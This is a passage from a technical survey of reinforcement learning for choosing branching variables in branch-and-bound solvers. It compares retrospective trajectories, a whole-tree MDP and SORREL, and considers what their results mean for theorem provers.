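This is the sum rule for proof trees, with 2 subtracted because each split adds two nodes. The learner can evaluate a split by the subtree below it instead of by the whole search, which may take thousands of steps.

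According to *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound*, the difficulty is that a subtree's size can depend on work done elsewhere in the tree. A good solution found in another branch becomes the incumbent and lets the solver close nodes sooner. Under breadth-first search, for example, the number of nodes below one child depends on which splits the solver makes below the other.

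Depth-first search removes this dependence. The solver finishes one subtree before it starts the next, and the best solution in a finished subtree is the same whichever splits the solver used to find it. The node and the incumbent when the solver reaches it therefore determine the subtree's size under a given splitting policy. But many solvers use other rules to choose nodes, because depth-first search has a reputation for being slow.

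### Cutting a finished search into connected paths

*Reinforcement Learning for Branch-and-Bound Optimisation using Retrospective Trajectories* (Parsonson, Laterre and Barrett, 2022) lets the solver jump between nodes in any order and rearranges the data after the search ends. The method takes the highest node not yet used, chooses a closed leaf below it and turns the route between them into a training path. It repeats this until every node where the agent made a decision belongs to exactly one path. Each step has a reward of -1, except the step that closes a branch, which has a reward of 0.

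Every path is connected, and its length depends on the depth of the tree rather than the total number of nodes. On set-covering problems with 500 constraints and 1,000 variables, an agent trained on these paths needed about a fourteenth as many nodes as one trained on the original sequence of steps. The agent trained on the original sequence saw only the current node and some overall bounds, so the next node could come from a part of the tree it knew nothing about. This is the clearest evidence here that jumps can make learning hard when the state is a single node. However, the paths were also far shorter than the original episodes, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of jumps.

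Parsonson and colleagues also reported trees three to five times smaller than those of an earlier agent designed for depth-first search. However, when the team behind the whole-tree process reproduced the work, they found that the baseline in the 2022 paper had learned from rearranged paths, unlike the agent it was meant to represent. In their tests on set covering, the depth-first agent did slightly better, with 176 nodes against 183.

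Splitting the search into paths also changes the objective. Without discounting, the rewards in a search with N decision nodes and P paths total −(N − P), because the last step on each path has no penalty. A search with 10 nodes in 2 paths totals −8, while a larger search with 12 nodes in 5 paths totals −7. An agent that learns to shorten each path therefore doesn't necessarily learn to keep the tree small. Parsonson and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that a reward of −1 per step doesn't account for how an early decision can affect many paths.

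They also acknowledge that the agent still can't observe everything that matters. A path contains no jumps, but activity in other subtrees can change the incumbent and so determine when the path ends. They suggest letting one agent choose both the node and the variable, as TacticZero chooses both the fringe and the tactic.

A prover could also learn from connected paths, but the training code would have to use each tactic call once, rather than each node once, and let several paths start at the same goal. Using each node once covers every decision in a solver because the solver splits each node only once. A prover may try several tactics on one goal, so if the training code used the goal q ∨ p only once, it would keep either `left` or `right` and lose the other.

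Shaping rewards would then telescope along each path, but the data would no longer include the jumps, leaving no record from which a search controller could learn.

### Branch and bound, with the whole tree as the state

The 2025 process takes the whole search tree as its state, meaning all nodes, the links between them and the incumbent (the best solution found so far). Each split has a reward of −2, and there is no discounting. The rule for choosing the next node is part of the environment, so each split leads to a single next tree and the process is an ordinary MDP.

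Under depth-first search, the equation for the whole tree simplifies to one for the current subtree, so the network that chooses the variable needs only the current node and the incumbent. Treating the whole tree as the state is still useful for showing which updates are correct.

For a single step, these updates match those of a tree MDP, but they differ when the learner looks several steps ahead. After three splits within one unfinished subtree, a depth-first solver has added six nodes and has four open. Applying the tree-MDP equation three times instead expands every branch by three levels, adding 14 nodes and leaving eight open. A depth-first solver doesn't generally pass through that tree, because it has to finish everything below the first child before starting the second.

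The team compared agents on 100 unseen problems of each of four kinds. These are the average numbers of nodes, so lower is better:

| Agent | Set covering | Auctions | Independent set | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-tree process | 152 | 98 | 103 | 237 |
| Tree MDP, Q-learning | 176 | 203 | 168 | 266 |
| Tree MDP, policy gradient | 649 | 168 | 154 | 437 |
| Retrospective paths | 183 | 103 | 223 | 250 |
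| Imitation of an expert rule | 134 | 84 | 40 | 272 |

The whole-tree agent did best among the four trained with reinforcement learning, but the choice of state explains only a small part of its lead. The team found that most of the improvement came from a different loss function, which trains the network to predict a distribution over tree sizes instead of a single number. Looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced the whole-tree agent's average on set covering from 158.9 nodes to 152.3, or about 4%, and made the tree-MDP agent worse. These results fit the theory, though the benefit is small.

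Results were less consistent on larger problems. The whole-tree agent had the smallest trees of the four on set covering and auctions, but the largest on knapsack problems, with 37,098 nodes against 22,631 for Q-learning on a tree MDP. Averaged over all four kinds of problem, the imitating agent needed fewer than half as many nodes as the whole-tree agent. The team attributes this gap mainly to the value network, which has to evaluate subtrees far larger than any it was trained on.

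### Rewarding an improved bound

In *SORREL*, Feng and Yang (2025) keep single nodes as states but change how a tree's rewards combine. They define a node's return as the average discounted reward over random walks that start at the node and move down to one child at a time. Their Bellman operator, the rule that updates value estimates, therefore averages the two children's values, whereas a tree MDP would add them. They prove that repeated updates converge to a single solution.

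Their reward is the improvement in the *dual bound*, which is the objective value of the relaxed solution at a node. No valid solution below that node can have a lower value. For a split, the reward is the lower of the two children's bounds minus the parent's bound. If the walk always moves to the child with the lower bound, the reward equals the difference in potentials, Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Feng and Yang deliberately combine this plain difference with γ below 1 to favour early improvements. This breaks the third condition for the telescoping sum. At γ = 0.9, a bound that rises from 10 to 14 and then to 15 gives a return of 4 + 0.9 = 4.9, while one that rises from 10 to 11 and then to 15 gives 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. Improving the bound is the whole objective here, so there is no separate task reward whose optimal policies the shaping could preserve or change.

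SORREL produced smaller trees than the other learned methods in its main comparisons. On larger set-covering problems, it averaged 485 nodes, compared with 1,915 and 2,411 for two agents based on tree MDPs. SORREL also began training on recorded decisions of existing solver rules and later imitated its own best searches. Feng and Yang tested how much those two features contributed, but their tests don't isolate the effect of the new operator or the bound reward. They note that SORREL does not benefit from longer training.

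### From solvers to provers

None of these four studies compares an agent shaped by a potential over the whole tree with an otherwise identical agent trained without shaping. TacticZero uses progress rewards but has no comparison run without them, and the solver studies use step costs or improved bounds as the objective itself. The results of all four studies concern the choice of state and apply only partly to provers.

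A branch-and-bound solver has to close every branch, whereas a prover needs only one proof. When the solver jumps, it switches between branches that all have to be closed, as a prover does when it moves between the two goals left by `induction k`. The solver never undoes a split, so it has no equivalent of giving up on `left` and trying `right`. A bad split makes the tree larger but can't make the problem unsolvable. The solver results are therefore more informative about tactics that leave several goals than about backtracking out of dead ends.

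For the same reason, solvers have an easier learning problem. Given enough time, even random splits lead to a solution, so the learner can compare every completed search by size. A prover that fails fifty times on a theorem gets the same task reward each time. A good potential might therefore help provers more than solvers, but the solver experiments can't confirm this.

The number of possible actions also differs. In the four-problem comparison, a solver chose from about 30 to 480 variables in training and up to 980 on the larger problems, few enough for a network to score every one. Tactics can take arbitrary expressions as arguments, so a prover can't list them all, and a value estimate can rank only the tactics that the policy proposes. TacticZero avoided this by choosing arguments from a list, which Wu and colleagues describe as a limitation.

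Depth-first search is also a less useful remedy for a prover than for a solver. It works for solvers because a finished subtree passes on the same best solution however the solver reached it. This isn't true of goals that share a metavariable. In the earlier example with 2?x + 5 ≤ 10, the number the prover picks for ?x determines whether it can still prove the inequality, even if the search is strictly depth-first.
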